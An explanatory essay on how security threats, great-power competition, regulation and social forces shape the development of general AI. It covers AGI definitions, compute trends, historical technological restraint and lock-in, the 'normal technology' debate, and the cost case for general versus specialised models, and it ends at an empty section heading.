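# How security threats, great-power rivalry, regulation and society shape the path from narrow to general AI

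## What narrow AI, general AI and non-technical forces are

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computing that builds machines to do tasks that people do with their minds, such as recognising a face, translating a sentence or planning a route. For most of the field's history, each working product did only one such task. A chess program, for example, could not read an X-ray. In recent years, the leading companies have put much of their effort into models that handle many tasks, and several have announced that they aim to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive tasks.

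The speed of that effort, the kind of machine it produces and who gains from it depend partly on laboratory discoveries and partly on non-technical forces. A non-technical force is a cause outside research that changes which AI systems people build, when they build them, and who controls and uses them. The four that matter most here are threats to computer security, competition between great powers, regulation, and the social setting, including public opinion and the workers and towns that AI affects.

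### From one task to many

A narrow AI system is built for one task or a small family of tasks. A standard example is AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the three-dimensional shape of a protein. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) describes it as superhuman in a single domain. A general-purpose model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Gemini, can write a letter, correct a computer program and explain a tax form without anyone rebuilding it between tasks. The definition of general-purpose AI in *Keep the Future Human* (2023) includes the ability to adapt to tasks the system wasn't specifically trained for.

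Narrow AI can be powerful and harmful. In *AI Governance* (2018), Allan Dafoe, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, applied the term "narrow" to any powerful ability that AI develops separately from other abilities. His examples were systems that far surpass people at cybersecurity, surveillance, persuasion or finance.

Real language models are hard to classify as either narrow or general AI. *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), a Google DeepMind paper, rates both narrow and general AI on the same scale of performance levels. "Emerging" means equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person. "Competent" means at least the 50th percentile of adults who have the skill in question, "Expert" the 90th, "Exceptional" the 99th, and "Superhuman" better than everyone. The paper rated the best language models of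 September 2023 as Competent narrow AI for short essays and simple coding, but as only Emerging AGI across the whole range of tasks, because they were still weak at most things, including mathematics and factual accuracy.

The same system could therefore be narrow or general, depending on how much of its work one looked at. In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) replace the two columns, narrow and general, with five grades of generality. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of such measures, they objected that Morris and colleagues had treated generality as something a system either has or lacks. A later framework, also from Google DeepMind, drops the single grade. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) split general intelligence into ten faculties, such as memory, reasoning, learning and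 social cognition. They propose testing a system on each faculty, giving the same tests to a representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education, and plotting the share of those adults the system outperforms. The resulting profile is uneven for present systems, which score far above most people on some faculties and below them on others. They expect that a system below the human median on even one faculty will probably struggle with some real-world work.

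Nobody can yet draw that profile in full. Burnell and colleagues found large gaps in the existing tests for attention, learning, social cognition and metacognition (knowing what one knows). Many of the good tests are also public, so a model may have been trained on the answers. Current frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models of their time) are general across text tasks but uneven, and the evidence does not allow a much more precise description.

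### Two definitions of AGI

Definitions of AGI differ in the degree of generality they require. OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Morris and colleagues propose a series of levels instead of a single threshold, but they consider one level, Competent AGI, the best match for many older definitions. A system reaches that level if it performs at least as well as the median skilled adult on most cognitive tasks, including learning new skills.

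A model might perform at the 60th percentile of skilled adults on most cognitive tasks and learn new ones readily, but need a person to assign each job and check the result. Under the DeepMind scheme, it is a Competent AGI. It fails the test in OpenAI's charter because it is not highly autonomous and because four in ten skilled adults still do the work better. Morris and colleagues place the charter's threshold at Exceptional AGI, two levels higher. The definitions also differ on autonomy. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that the DeepMind scheme grades autonomy on a separate scale and does not make it a condition of the level.

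The reverse is also possible. A fleet of software agents might do most paid work better than the staff they replaced, without supervision, but be unable to learn anything their training had left out. The fleet would meet the charter's definition but would not count as general in the DeepMind grid. The two definitions also seem to differ on physical work. Morris and colleagues don't require it, while "economically valuable work" would seem to include jobs such as plumbing. They doubt that OpenAI meant to include physical work, since the company closed its robotics division in 2021.

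Definitions of AGI differ on whether a system must be in use to qualify, and this affects whether non-technical forces can delay AGI itself. Morris and colleagues argue that demonstrating the ability should suffice, because requiring actual use would bring in legal and social hurdles. METR's *AGI*, a short overview from an organisation that evaluates AI models, mentions two definitions that do measure use, one based on $100 billion in profits and the other on economic growth of 10% a year. Under those, a licensing law or a strike could postpone the arrival of AGI, whereas under the DeepMind definition it could postpone only the effects, unless it also held back the research. A forecast of when AGI will come is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which kind of definition it uses.

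Some people no longer treat AGI as a single threshold. In a 2024 interview quoted in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?*, OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman said he no longer thought of AGI as a moment in time. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) recommends that governments instead watch for three abilities: sophisticated cyberattack, expert-level virology, and AI research without human help. This is sensible advice for deciding when to intervene, though a system could have all three abilities and still be unable to fold clothes.

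### Capability in late 2026

In September 2023, Morris and colleagues judged that no public system had reached the level of Competent AGI. In 2026, Genewein and colleagues at the same company used that level as their benchmark and judged current models "already superhuman in many respects (but not yet general enough)".

The recent achievements they list illustrate the first half of that verdict. Mathematics, one of AI's weak spots in 2023, had become one of its strongest areas. OpenAI used a model to construct a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids. It also generated hundreds of mathematical manuscripts in a single batch, many of them formalised in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step of a proof. In software, AI systems translated a program of 500,000 lines from one programming language to another in under two weeks, and found and drafted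 repairs for nearly a thousand flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system.

These are showpieces, several of them reported by the developer, and they show little about the tasks the same models do poorly. Genewein and colleagues offer them as examples of what frontier models can do only at steep cost, but cite estimates that the price of reaching a fixed benchmark score has fallen between fivefold and thirteenfold a year since 2023.

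### Where the question came from

The idea of studying these outside forces together, as things that bear on the arrival of AGI, goes back at least to a meeting in San Francisco on 10 August 2017. Its host was the Foresight Institute, a non-profit organisation concerned with nanotechnology, computer security and AI. Some twenty people came, from OpenAI, Google Brain, the Electronic Frontier Foundation and several research institutes. They had gathered partly because some researchers had begun to expect AGI sooner, and their own estimates ran from 0 to 80 years. (The zeros came from people who thought that civilisation already was a superintelligence, a system far more capable than people across almost all cognitive tasks, or that a primitive AGI already existed.)

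Because the estimates varied so widely, the participants thought it more useful to examine what could go wrong along the way. Duettmann (2017), in *Artificial General Intelligence: Timeframes & Policy*, set out three areas of risk: flaws in cybersecurity; near-term effects such as autonomous weapons, surveillance, unrest and the concentration of power in companies; and cooperation between great powers. One of her reasons for distrusting forecasts is that timelines are "not exogenous" to what the relevant actors do. Capability research, safety research, coordination and political events can all change when general AI arrives, and a forecast that treats the date as fixed may persuade people that nothing can be done. (Whether technology follows its own course, as technological determinism holds, is an older dispute.) Her point summarises a discussion and is not backed by a model or data. The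 paper does not indicate how far any of these factors could move the date.

For the second meeting, in 2018, 72% of survey respondents wanted to focus on coordination, above all between the great powers. The resulting paper, *Artificial General Intelligence: Coordination & Great Powers*, by Duettmann, Afanasjeva and colleagues, covered governments, militaries, private companies and cybersecurity. At the third meeting, in June 2019, participants looked for practical ways to cooperate, especially with China. Their proposals, reported in *Artificial General Intelligence: Toward Cooperation* by Duettmann, Karp and colleagues, ranged from partnerships between laboratories to shared standards for recording how developers train a model.

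Dafoe's August 2018 agenda turned the same concerns into a research programme. He divided the field into three clusters and compared the work to building a city. The technical landscape corresponds to the price and strength of steel, AI politics to the conflicting wishes of developers, residents and businesses, and ideal governance to the master plan. Regulation, which had no heading among the 2017 risk areas, appears in the second cluster next to public opinion. Dafoe also asked for an account of how measurable inputs turn into progress, which the Foresight papers lacked. Without one, it is hard to tell how much an outside event matters.

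### The inputs to AI progress

Dafoe named five likely inputs: computing power (compute), talent, data, insight and money. Insight here mostly means better algorithms, the procedures by which a model learns and runs. Three of the trends are now fairly well measured. According to Genewein and colleagues, the amount of compute that a dollar buys has grown about 1.5 times a year, spending on AI hardware about 2.5 times a year, and algorithmic efficiency about 3 times a year, which means that a developer needs a third as much compute each year to reach the same result. The three multiply:

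1.5 × 2.5 × 3 = 11.25

They round this down to tenfold yearly growth in "effective compute" and warn that each factor is uncertain. One estimate of the algorithms factor is 6 rather than 3.

If an outside force, such as a loss of investor confidence or a government cap on spending, stopped hardware budgets from growing but did not shrink them, effective compute would grow by a factor of roughly 4.5 a year instead of 11.25. After five years it would have grown about 1,800 times instead of about 180,000 times. Progress would continue, but nobody knows how much less capable the models would be, because it is unclear how reliably extra compute turns into new abilities.

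Besides money, non-technical forces can affect compute, data, algorithms and the supply of skilled people. A government can cut a rival's compute by forbidding the sale of advanced chips, and a town can limit compute on a smaller scale by refusing a data centre. Courts and legislatures affect data when they decide whether a developer may train on copyrighted books or medical records. Algorithms spread through publication, but fear of theft or misuse can stop developers from publishing. OpenAI predicted in its 2018 charter that safety and security concerns would reduce what it published. Skilled foreign workers need visas, and the 2018 Foresight paper raised changes to immigration law as a way to attract talent. The 2019 paper noted that the United States had begun to scrutinise Chinese academic exchanges and to tighten the screening of foreign investment.

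Whether such a push works depends on how easily one input can replace another. If progress is the product of its inputs, an actor with half the chips can catch up by doubling the efficiency of its algorithms. Dafoe also considered the possibility that progress equals the smallest of the inputs, MIN(X, Y, Z). In that case, a shortage of one input limits progress however abundant the others are, and suddenly relieving it produces a jump. Compute and algorithms look more like the first case, since more efficient algorithms by definition need less compute. Data might have fit the second, but Genewein and colleagues think models may get around a shortage by training on data they generate themselves. It is less clear whether other inputs can replace skilled people, and the answer may change as AI does more of the research.

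### Speed, direction and distribution

An outside force can change three things about the path to AGI. The first is speed, or how fast capability grows, as in the example of the frozen hardware budget. Slower progress could still lead to an abrupt transition. Duettmann reported an argument that a later AGI would arrive when computers are more powerful, so it could improve itself within weeks or days and leave people little time to react. The following year, she and her colleagues made the opposing case that coordination gives people more time to solve safety and security problems.

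Direction means the kind of system developers build. A defence ministry that funds software to break into networks and a health service that funds protein models may spend the same amount on the same chips but get different systems. The order in which capabilities arrive also matters. Dafoe asked how likely it was that AI capable of giving wise advice would come before AI capable of a decisive first strike in cyberspace. Morris and colleagues worry that a model could acquire strong chemical engineering skills before strong ethical reasoning.

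Distribution is who controls the systems and who can use them. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) contrasts a future in which a handful of companies control superintelligence with one in which people hold that power widely. The statement retains OpenAI's mission of making AGI benefit everyone but does not define AGI. Altman favours the second future, which suits a company that sells access to millions, but the contrast holds whatever his motives. A company could finish a model and offer it to anyone with an account or, under pressure from a government worried about cyberattacks, only to a few dozen approved organisations. The model's abilities would be the same in both cases, but most of the world could use them only in the first.

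## Whether societies can steer a technology

Security threats, rivalry, laws and public opinion can change the path to general AI only if societies have some choice about the technologies they build. Scholars have long disagreed about how much choice they have. Technological determinism is the view that technology develops largely by its own logic and that societies adapt to the results. Social construction is the view that people's tastes, laws, budgets and quarrels determine what form a technology takes, and that it could have turned out differently.

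### Determinism and social construction

Karl Marx wrote that the hand-mill gives a society with the feudal lord, and the steam-mill one with the industrial capitalist. Smith (1994), in *Does Technology Drive History?*, traces the modern debate to that remark. The economic historian Robert Heilbroner later defended a more limited determinism. He argued that under capitalism an "economic force field" guides which inventions people adopt, so we can say much more about the path of technical change in nineteenth-century America than in ancient China.

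Matthijs Maas, an AI governance researcher, disputes using that argument to set premodern history aside. In *No True Scotland*, he points out that historians still disagree about what made the industrial revolution possible, with candidates including cheap coal, the printing press and a culture of improvement. Without an agreed answer, it's hard to dismiss the unusual technological paths of earlier societies as dead ends. This is a fair objection to the idea of a single path through history, but it doesn't show that a modern company or state with competitors close behind has as much freedom as an isolated kingdom had.

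Historians who study where particular technologies came from mostly favour social construction, according to Smith. For example, Maas (2022) notes in *Paths Untaken* that electric cars had an equal share of the American market in the 1900s. They lost it partly because buyers came to see petrol cars as more masculine and better suited to touring. A determinist could reply that motor transport of some kind spread almost everywhere. Both accounts can be true, since taste could help decide which engine won even if no country was likely to do without motor vehicles for long.

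In a 2015 article, Allan Dafoe used this difference of scale to reconcile the two positions. Historians who look closely see people choosing, arguing and changing their minds, but the same history can look much more like a fixed course when viewed over centuries and continents. Dafoe also proposed a mechanism by which the small choices would produce the large pattern.

### How competition narrows the choice

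He called the mechanism military–economic adaptationism. It can be set out in four steps:

1. Groups can choose. A state, company or people may adopt a technology, adapt it or refuse it.
2. Some technologies give their adopters more military or economic power.
3. Groups compete. Those that refuse power-giving technologies lose ground to those that adopt them, or give in and copy them.
4. Over large scales and long periods, choice therefore narrows, and power-giving technologies spread whatever most groups would have preferred.

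This outcome can occur even if nobody wants it and machines have no will of their own. In a 2022 handbook chapter, Dafoe applied the idea to AI, warning that ungoverned military and economic competition could pull humanity's future towards whatever is most adaptive, at the expense of what is good. Competitors might give up safety, privacy and equality, among other things.

Plenty of evidence shows that groups can choose whether to adopt a technology. According to Maas's 2022 survey, English investors neglected mechanised sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed that Parliament had outlawed them. Japan's Tokugawa rulers banned firearms for some 250 years, though historians dispute how complete the ban was. The case also supports the claim that competition limits such choices. Japan could maintain the ban while it faced little foreign pressure, but American warships ended its isolation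 in the 1850s.

It is hard to predict which technologies will give states power, and how soon. *Engines of power*, a 2023 study by Jeffrey Ding and Dafoe, examines how armed forces adopted electricity. The change took many decades and affected communications, fortifications, transport and weapon controls. How much a military gained depended on the electrical talent, industry and infrastructure in its country's civilian economy. If AI follows the same pattern, a state that delays a particular military use may lose little, while one that holds back its civilian industry could be militarily weaker years later. Dafoe expects AI to transform politics and the economy faster than most earlier general-purpose technologies did, which would shorten the time a state could delay without losing much.

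Competition between states is the one step that researchers have tested on a large scale. Milner and Solstad, in *Technological Change and the International System*, start from a model in which a government chooses its level of support for a new technology, s, from 0 (block it) to 1 (support it fully). Established firms reward the government for blocking the technology and consumers reward it for support. All three suffer if the country loses a dispute with a foreign power. In equilibrium, the government chooses the s that maximises

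3V(s; τ) + g_f(s) + g_c(s)

V is the expected payoff from foreign disputes, and it counts three times because the government, firms and consumers all share it. The other two terms are what firms and consumers gain or lose from the technology itself. τ is the competitiveness of the international system, which rises when disputes become likelier or when power is spread more evenly among states. A higher τ makes each extra unit of support more valuable as protection, so the government chooses a higher s. Firms also have less reason to resist, because a defeat would hurt them too.

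Milner and Solstad tested this prediction against the spread of twenty technologies, including railways, telephones and tractors, across nearly 160 countries from 1820 to 2008. On average, use per head grew by 4.26% a year. When power was one standard deviation less concentrated, use per head grew by 5.6% a year, about 31% faster. At those rates, use would double in about 12 years instead of 16.

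The data contain more than 80,000 observations, but concentration has the same value for every country in a given year. That leaves only 188 yearly readings, so the evidence is weaker than the number of observations suggests. The largest jumps in concentration came after peaks in war. Milner and Solstad repeated the test on yearly averages, and the relationship held. Changes in concentration also helped to predict later changes in adoption. These results are good evidence that rivalry speeds up the spread of technology, though something else that changed with the balance of power could explain part of the relationship.

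Milner and Solstad study the adoption of technology, and most countries adopt technologies invented elsewhere. They think their theory may fit cutting-edge and militarily vital technology less well, because a few leading states can agree to withhold it. The United States and the Soviet Union cooperated in this way to limit the spread of nuclear technology. Rivalry could therefore push most governments to adopt ordinary AI tools while the leading states keep frontier models to themselves.

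A state that refuses a technology does not always lose out to its rivals. Maas counts roughly 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes that states undertook or considered, most of which they abandoned. South Korea gave up its programme in the 1970s and became rich under American military protection. An ally can protect a state from the penalty that the theory predicts, and so can a treaty that also restrains its rivals. Dafoe accepts that global institutions could in principle govern these competitive pressures, but he considers great-power rivalry among the hardest dynamics to govern.

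Military–economic adaptationism is therefore most convincing as an account of long-run pressure. It gives little guidance about a period of ten or fifteen years, the period that matters if general AI is close, although formal models of races do deal with shorter periods. Adaptationism also doesn't predict which version of a technology competitors will adopt.

### How an early choice becomes hard to reverse

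Countries that wanted nuclear power in the 1950s could choose from several reactor designs. Light-water reactors use ordinary water to cool the core and to slow the neutrons that sustain the reaction. Britain and France developed reactors that used gas and graphite, and Canada developed one that used heavy water. Light water came to dominate the world market. In a 1990 study, the economist Robin Cowan argued that this was largely because of the US Navy, even though many engineers and economists thought other designs might be better.

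The Navy needed a compact reactor for submarines and put a great deal of money and engineering into light-water reactors. The submarine *Nautilus*, launched in 1954, and the civilian power station that opened at Shippingport, Pennsylvania, in 1957 both used one. By the time rival designs were ready for the market, manufacturers had years of experience with light-water reactors, and electricity companies knew more about how they performed.

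A made-up example shows why a head start can matter more than quality. Suppose that the first plant of design A costs 100 and the first plant of design B costs 90. Each time builders double the number of plants they have completed of one design, its cost falls by 10%. If a navy pays for eight plants of design A, which is three doublings, the cost of the next one is

100 × 0.9³ ≈ 73

An electricity company will then choose A at 73 over B at 90, and its order makes A cheaper still. With the same experience, B would have cost about 66, so buyers who each chose sensibly have ended up with the more expensive technology. This is lock-in, where an early choice has become too costly to reverse, even if another would have been better.

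We know B was better in the example because we were given the numbers. In real cases, nobody can be sure which design was better, because the losing one never received the same investment. Lock-in is also seldom complete. Canada, for example, kept its heavy-water reactors. Cowan's history still makes it very plausible that the Navy, which wanted reactors for submarines, unintentionally set the direction of civilian nuclear power in much of the world.

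Sara Hooker, then a researcher at Google, made a similar argument about AI in a 2020 essay, "The Hardware Lottery". An idea wins this lottery when it succeeds because it suits the available hardware and software, whether or not it is better than the alternatives. Her main example is the neural network, a program that learns by adjusting the strengths of many simple connections. Researchers had worked out the main ingredients by the late 1980s, but ordinary processors ran large networks slowly. Graphics processors, which companies had developed for video games, were well suited to the required arithmetic. In 2012, researchers used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that could recognise cats, and a year later another team did comparable work with a few graphics processors.

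Maas includes neural networks in his history of delayed technologies. He suggests that the hardware lottery may have held them back by decades, because early attention and funding went to symbolic AI, which works with explicit rules and logic. The length of the delay is a guess, since we can't know how the field would have developed with different chips in the 1980s. Neural networks also needed large collections of data, which the internet later supplied.

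Neural networks did eventually prevail, which suggests that lock-in in computing can break when an outside industry supplies new equipment. Until that happens, the people who buy and design chips have considerable influence over which ideas researchers have the resources to try. Today's AI chips are built around the arithmetic of large neural networks, so a very different approach would start at a disadvantage even if it were safer. Maas sees hardware investment as a possible tool for governments, which could redirect it to favour some lines of research over others. They would have to act early and know which line they wanted.

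### Technologies that people refused

Choosing between versions of a technology is a weaker kind of steering than refusing it altogether. A refusal is good evidence of steering only if somebody had a strong reason to go ahead, so a company dropping an unprofitable product doesn't count. The research group AI Impacts applies this condition in its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*, where a case qualifies if an actor could have expected to capture substantial value from a technology but held back over harms that would not directly affect that actor.

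Supersonic airliners mostly fail that test. The US Congress stopped funding Boeing's planned aircraft in 1971, amid worries about noise and cost. Britain and France went ahead with Concorde, which carried passengers from 1976 until 2003. Only fourteen entered airline service, because the aircraft burned a lot of fuel for about a hundred seats. Risk also played a part, since the United States banned civil supersonic flight over land in 1973 because of sonic booms, which removed many of the best routes. But the aircraft sold badly even though two governments accepted the drawbacks. The equivalent in AI would be a model that few customers wanted to pay for.

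Societies rejected human cloning mainly on safety and moral grounds. After scientists in Scotland announced the birth of Dolly the sheep in 1997, many countries outlawed attempts to clone a person. Cloned animals often died before or soon after birth, and many people would have objected even if cloning were safe. The bans faced little pressure because hardly anyone stood to gain much from cloning. Few parents wanted a cloned child, and a state that allowed cloning would have had no military advantage for decades, if ever.

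Germline editing makes changes to an embryo's genes that its descendants can inherit. It is more tempting than cloning because it might permanently remove an inherited disease from a family. But most couples at risk can already avoid passing on such a disease by screening embryos, so they have less reason to want editing. In 2018, the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twins whose genes he had edited. Scientists around the world condemned him, and a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison. The refusal to pursue germline editing clearly rests on risk, but how tempting the technology is remains uncertain. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* lists human genetic engineering only as a plausible case that its researchers have not investigated.

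Nuclear power is a much stronger case. *What we've learned so far from our technological temptations project* (Korzekwa, 2023) summarises research by Korzekwa's colleague Jeffrey Heninger on countries that blocked or discouraged nuclear power. Italy banned it. In the United States, according to Korzekwa, safety oversight made plants ten times as expensive to build. He estimates that such policies cost up to tens of billions of dollars a year and lead to up to thousands of deaths a year, largely through pollution from other power sources. AI Impacts' own table gives a lower financial cost of $1 billion to $10 billion a year, so these estimates are rough.

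Nuclear power is now often unprofitable too, partly because of the refusal to build it. Until about 1970, plants became cheaper as companies built more of them. Then regulation and public opposition raised costs, companies built fewer plants, and engineers had fewer chances to learn how to build them cheaply. Costs also rose in France, but much more gradually than in the United States. The learning process behind lock-in was working in reverse. A society that restricts a technology because of its risks can make it unprofitable, and later observers may conclude that it was never worth much.

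AI Impacts investigated two further cases with larger sums at stake. The first was spraying particles into the upper atmosphere to cool the planet, which might bring benefits of $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year at a thousandth of the cost. But climate scientists and campaigners have blocked even small experiments. The second was human challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine. Korzekwa thinks such trials might have brought covid vaccines into use more than a month earlier. Ethics boards had little reason to allow them, because people blame a board for approving a trial that goes wrong but seldom for blocking one that would have saved lives.

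Korzekwa's main doubt about all three cases is whether anyone could have captured much of the value as profit. Cleaner air benefits everyone who breathes it, but power companies can't charge them for it. A vaccine maker might have earned little more by selling its doses two months sooner. If the value was spread too widely for anyone to capture, nobody had a strong incentive to go ahead, and the cases are weaker evidence of self-restraint. Korzekwa expects companies to capture AI's value more easily than that of nuclear power or geoengineering, and he cites Microsoft's $10 billion investment in OpenAI as evidence that some already believed they could.

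Maas has gathered a much larger collection of delayed and abandoned technologies, and in a forum comment put it at about 160 candidate cases, many of which still needed proper analysis. The motives vary. The United States gave up several exotic nuclear weapons because of risk and treaty commitments. Soviet officials cancelled OGAS, an early computer network, and conflicts of interest among French officials ended the hovertrain project. In an AI case from the early 1990s, DARPA, the US military's research agency, ended a ten-year programme to develop "machines that think" and moved the money to more practical computing.

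Maas argues that we underestimate how often people have held back from developing dangerous technologies, because we remember the weapons that were built better than those that were cancelled. He is probably right about memory, but a list of cancelled projects can't show how common restraint is without a matching list of dangerous technologies that went ahead. His cases do show that states sometimes stop for reasons other than technical failure. In *The history, epistemology and strategy of technological restraint*, he cautions that the record doesn't show that restraint over AGI would be easy or wise, or even that it is currently desirable.

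Several conditions that helped societies restrain earlier technologies are weak or missing for AI. Maas mentions many years of work before any profit, control by a single institution, and public dislike of the technology. AI companies can sell each new model while they develop the next, and several of them compete. A ban would also be harder to enforce. Korzekwa points out that inspectors can recognise a nuclear plant during construction, but a data centre that trains an AI model may look much like one that updates a search engine. And while the world can tolerate a few breaches of the ban on germline editing, a single sufficiently powerful AI system might endanger everyone.

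Restraint is still possible. Korzekwa thinks norms could work if people came to see building AI in defiance of regulations the way they now see building an unlicensed nuclear reactor. Nuclear power will be a more useful precedent if powerful AI continues to need large facilities and equipment that governments can track. Past refusals are better evidence that societies can limit particular uses of a technology than that they can halt it completely, because in the strongest cases the activity was visible and regulators already had the power to block it.

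### AI as normal technology

*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, argues that even without refusing AI, societies may be able to control how quickly it changes them. By "normal" they mean that AI is a tool people can keep under control, and that its largest effects will unfold over decades. The word doesn't mean unimportant, since they also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies. They reject technological determinism, including the idea that AI will determine its own future.

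*AI as Normal Technology* bases its argument on separating the stages by which a technology spreads. In an example from Jotwell, a journal of legal reviews, building a new language model is invention, turning it into a legal research tool is innovation, and persuading law firms everywhere to use the tool is diffusion. Narayanan's slides, also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, divide diffusion into early adoption and adaptation. Each stage has its own speed limit. A developer may finish a new model within months, but a hospital still has to check that a product is safe, train its staff and decide who is responsible for mistakes. Improving the model's test scores does little to shorten those steps.

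Radiology fits the argument fairly well. In 2016, the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists, a prediction he has since withdrawn. Prospect reported in 2025 that the Mayo Clinic, a leading American hospital, was using more than 250 AI models, mostly in radiology, and had hired 55% more radiologists since Hinton's prediction. However, the clinic is only one employer, and because it adopted AI eagerly, the example is better evidence that AI is slow to replace workers than that employers are slow to adopt it.

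Narayanan and Kapoor published a companion essay, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, in September 2025. Interest in their argument had risen sharply after OpenAI released GPT-5, which disappointed many people. They found the increased interest strange, because one product is weak evidence about the long-term course of AI. By the same reasoning, an impressive new model would be weak evidence against their view. They accept that opposing worldviews can each seem obviously true to the people who hold them. The disagreement continued in May 2026, when Thompson (2026), in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, took "Is artificial intelligence normal?" as the fundamental question.

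A 2026 reply, *AI is Not Normal Technology*, accepts that AI may spread slowly through the economy but rejects the claim that it is merely a tool. The difference matters most inside the companies that build AI, which can use a model for AI research as soon as it runs, without waiting for hospitals, courts or law firms to adopt it. Genewein and colleagues describe how this could create a feedback loop in which AI systems speed up research, which produces more and better AI systems, which speed up research again. Korzekwa had seen the same problem with the comparison to nuclear power. Limits on building nuclear plants also slowed improvements to the technology, but developers may be able to make dangerous AI more capable with very little deployment.

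AI also spreads faster as it gets cheaper. Genewein and colleagues cautiously assume that the computing cost of a fixed AI task falls by a factor of four each year. At that rate, a task that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years. Cheap AI would still need approval in a hospital, but a criminal or a small firm with no approval process could use it immediately.

The reply is strong on capability but weaker on social effects. Narayanan and Kapoor can answer that invention can only go so fast too, since researchers need computing power and some experiments take time however clever the researcher is. Genewein and colleagues don't know when such limits would start to slow progress, and they treat "normal technology" as one possible outcome. The institutions that slow the use of AI in medicine or law have little control over a developer's internal research. To slow that research,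 a government would have to act on the developer itself, or on its supply of chips, electricity and money.

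## Why companies build general systems rather than narrow ones

A company that wants to sell AI can build a separate model for each job, or build one model and sell it for every job it can do. The leading developers have mostly built general models, and some chose to before anyone knew whether it would be profitable. The physicist Anthony Aguirre notes in *Keep the Future Human* that the founders of DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI all set out to build AGI. DeepMind dates from 2010 and OpenAI from 2015, but private investment in AI overtook public investment only in about 2018. Profit therefore can't fully explain why these companies want general AI. It better explains why investors and older companies, such as Microsoft and Meta, later put so much money into the same goal.

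### The commercial case

The commercial argument for general systems has four premises. A developer can spread one large training cost over many uses. Skills a model learns on one task carry over to others. Buyers pay more for a system that takes over a whole stretch of work than for one that helps with a single step. Investors value AI companies on the prospect of those higher payments.

A developer can spread the cost of a general model by selling it to both a law firm and a hospital, and doesn't have to pick one market in advance. But general models are also far more expensive to train. According to Aguirre, the narrow model AlphaFold needed only about 1/100,000 of the computing that went into GPT-4, the model OpenAI released in 2023. Computing is not the only cost, though. The maker of a narrow model must also find data, hire people who know the field and win customers, and must repeat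 this work for each new product.

Language models provide good support for the second premise, that skills carry over from one task to another. They learn by predicting text, and because people write about almost everything, predicting text well requires some grasp of many tasks. GPT-4 acquired abilities that its trainers had not planned. Even a job that looks narrow may require broad knowledge. A relatively small model can drive a car fairly reliably, but handling the rare situations that cause accidents takes a wider understanding of the world. Skills don't always carry over, though, and it's hard to see how training on novels would help a model predict the shape of a protein.

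Aguirre thinks AGI is so attractive to companies because it could replace workers. An employer who would never spend thousands of dollars a year on a productivity tool might spend that much to replace an employee's labour. He quotes the start-up investor Y Combinator, which has asked founders for AI agents (systems that take actions instead of only giving answers) that "automate the work entirely". However, Y Combinator wanted each agent to serve one industry. A buyer may want a whole job done without caring whether the same system can do other jobs.

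Whole jobs are also harder to automate than single steps. A system that gets each step right 97% of the time completes a 20-step job correctly only about 54% of the time, so someone has to check the work. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) argues that this need for checking explains why AI caught on first for chat, images and short pieces of code, where a person can judge the result in seconds.

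Investors back general systems because the potential revenue is so large. Aguirre puts the world economy at about $100 trillion a year. If wages make up roughly half of that, companies that together captured 1% of the wage bill would take in $500 billion a year, far more than the market for any single narrow product.

The weakest part of this argument is the assumption that developers would keep the money. Genewein and colleagues expect that the work today's models can do will become a commodity, with buyers able to switch between suppliers. Competition could then push prices down to the cost of running the models, leaving little to cover the cost of training them. Catalini and colleagues predict that profits will move to whatever stays scarce, such as trustworthy data for checking results and firms willing to insure them. General AI could therefore replace much labour and still be a poor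 investment for the companies that trained it.

### An invented example

The figures in this example are made up. A developer wants to serve ten tasks, such as translating contracts and answering customers' questions. Each task brings in 100 million jobs a year. A specialised model costs $20 million to train and 1 cent per job to run. A general model costs $150 million to train and, because it is larger, 3 cents per job to run. In the first year, ten specialised models cost

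10 × $20m + 1,000m × $0.01 = $210m

and one general model costs

$150m + 1,000m × $0.03 = $180m

The general model wins by $30 million, but changing one assumption can reverse the result.

| Assumption changed | Specialised models | General model |
|---|---|---|
| None | $210m | $180m |
| Each task brings in 400 million jobs | $240m | $270m |
| Only seven of the tasks find buyers | $147m | $171m |
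| The general model costs $1 billion to train | $210m | $1,030m |

Heavy use favours specialised models, because the general model's extra 2 cents per job eventually outweighs its saving on training. The two options cost the same at 250 million jobs per task. A general model that cost $1 billion to train would need at least 56 tasks to be cheaper than specialised ones, so a developer with such a model has a strong reason to look for new markets.

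The example also assumes that the general model does every job well without further work. If the developer had to spend more than $3 million per task on adapting and testing it, the original advantage would disappear. Demand for whole jobs, however, favors the general model. At 400 million jobs per task, the general model costs $30 million more, but the developer could recover that by charging an extra 0.75 cents per job for handling all ten tasks together.

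Running costs are falling quickly. If they fell to a quarter for both kinds of model, in line with the yearly fall that Genewein and colleagues assume, the break-even point would rise from 250 million jobs per task to 1 billion. Cheaper computing therefore helps the general model, unless its developer uses the savings to run a bigger model.

Developers can also combine general and narrow approaches. Aguirre describes companies training small, specialised models on the outputs of larger ones, a technique called distillation, to get models that run on cheaper hardware. He also suggests using half of a computing budget for general training and half to make the model excellent at a few tasks.

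### Services in place of one agent

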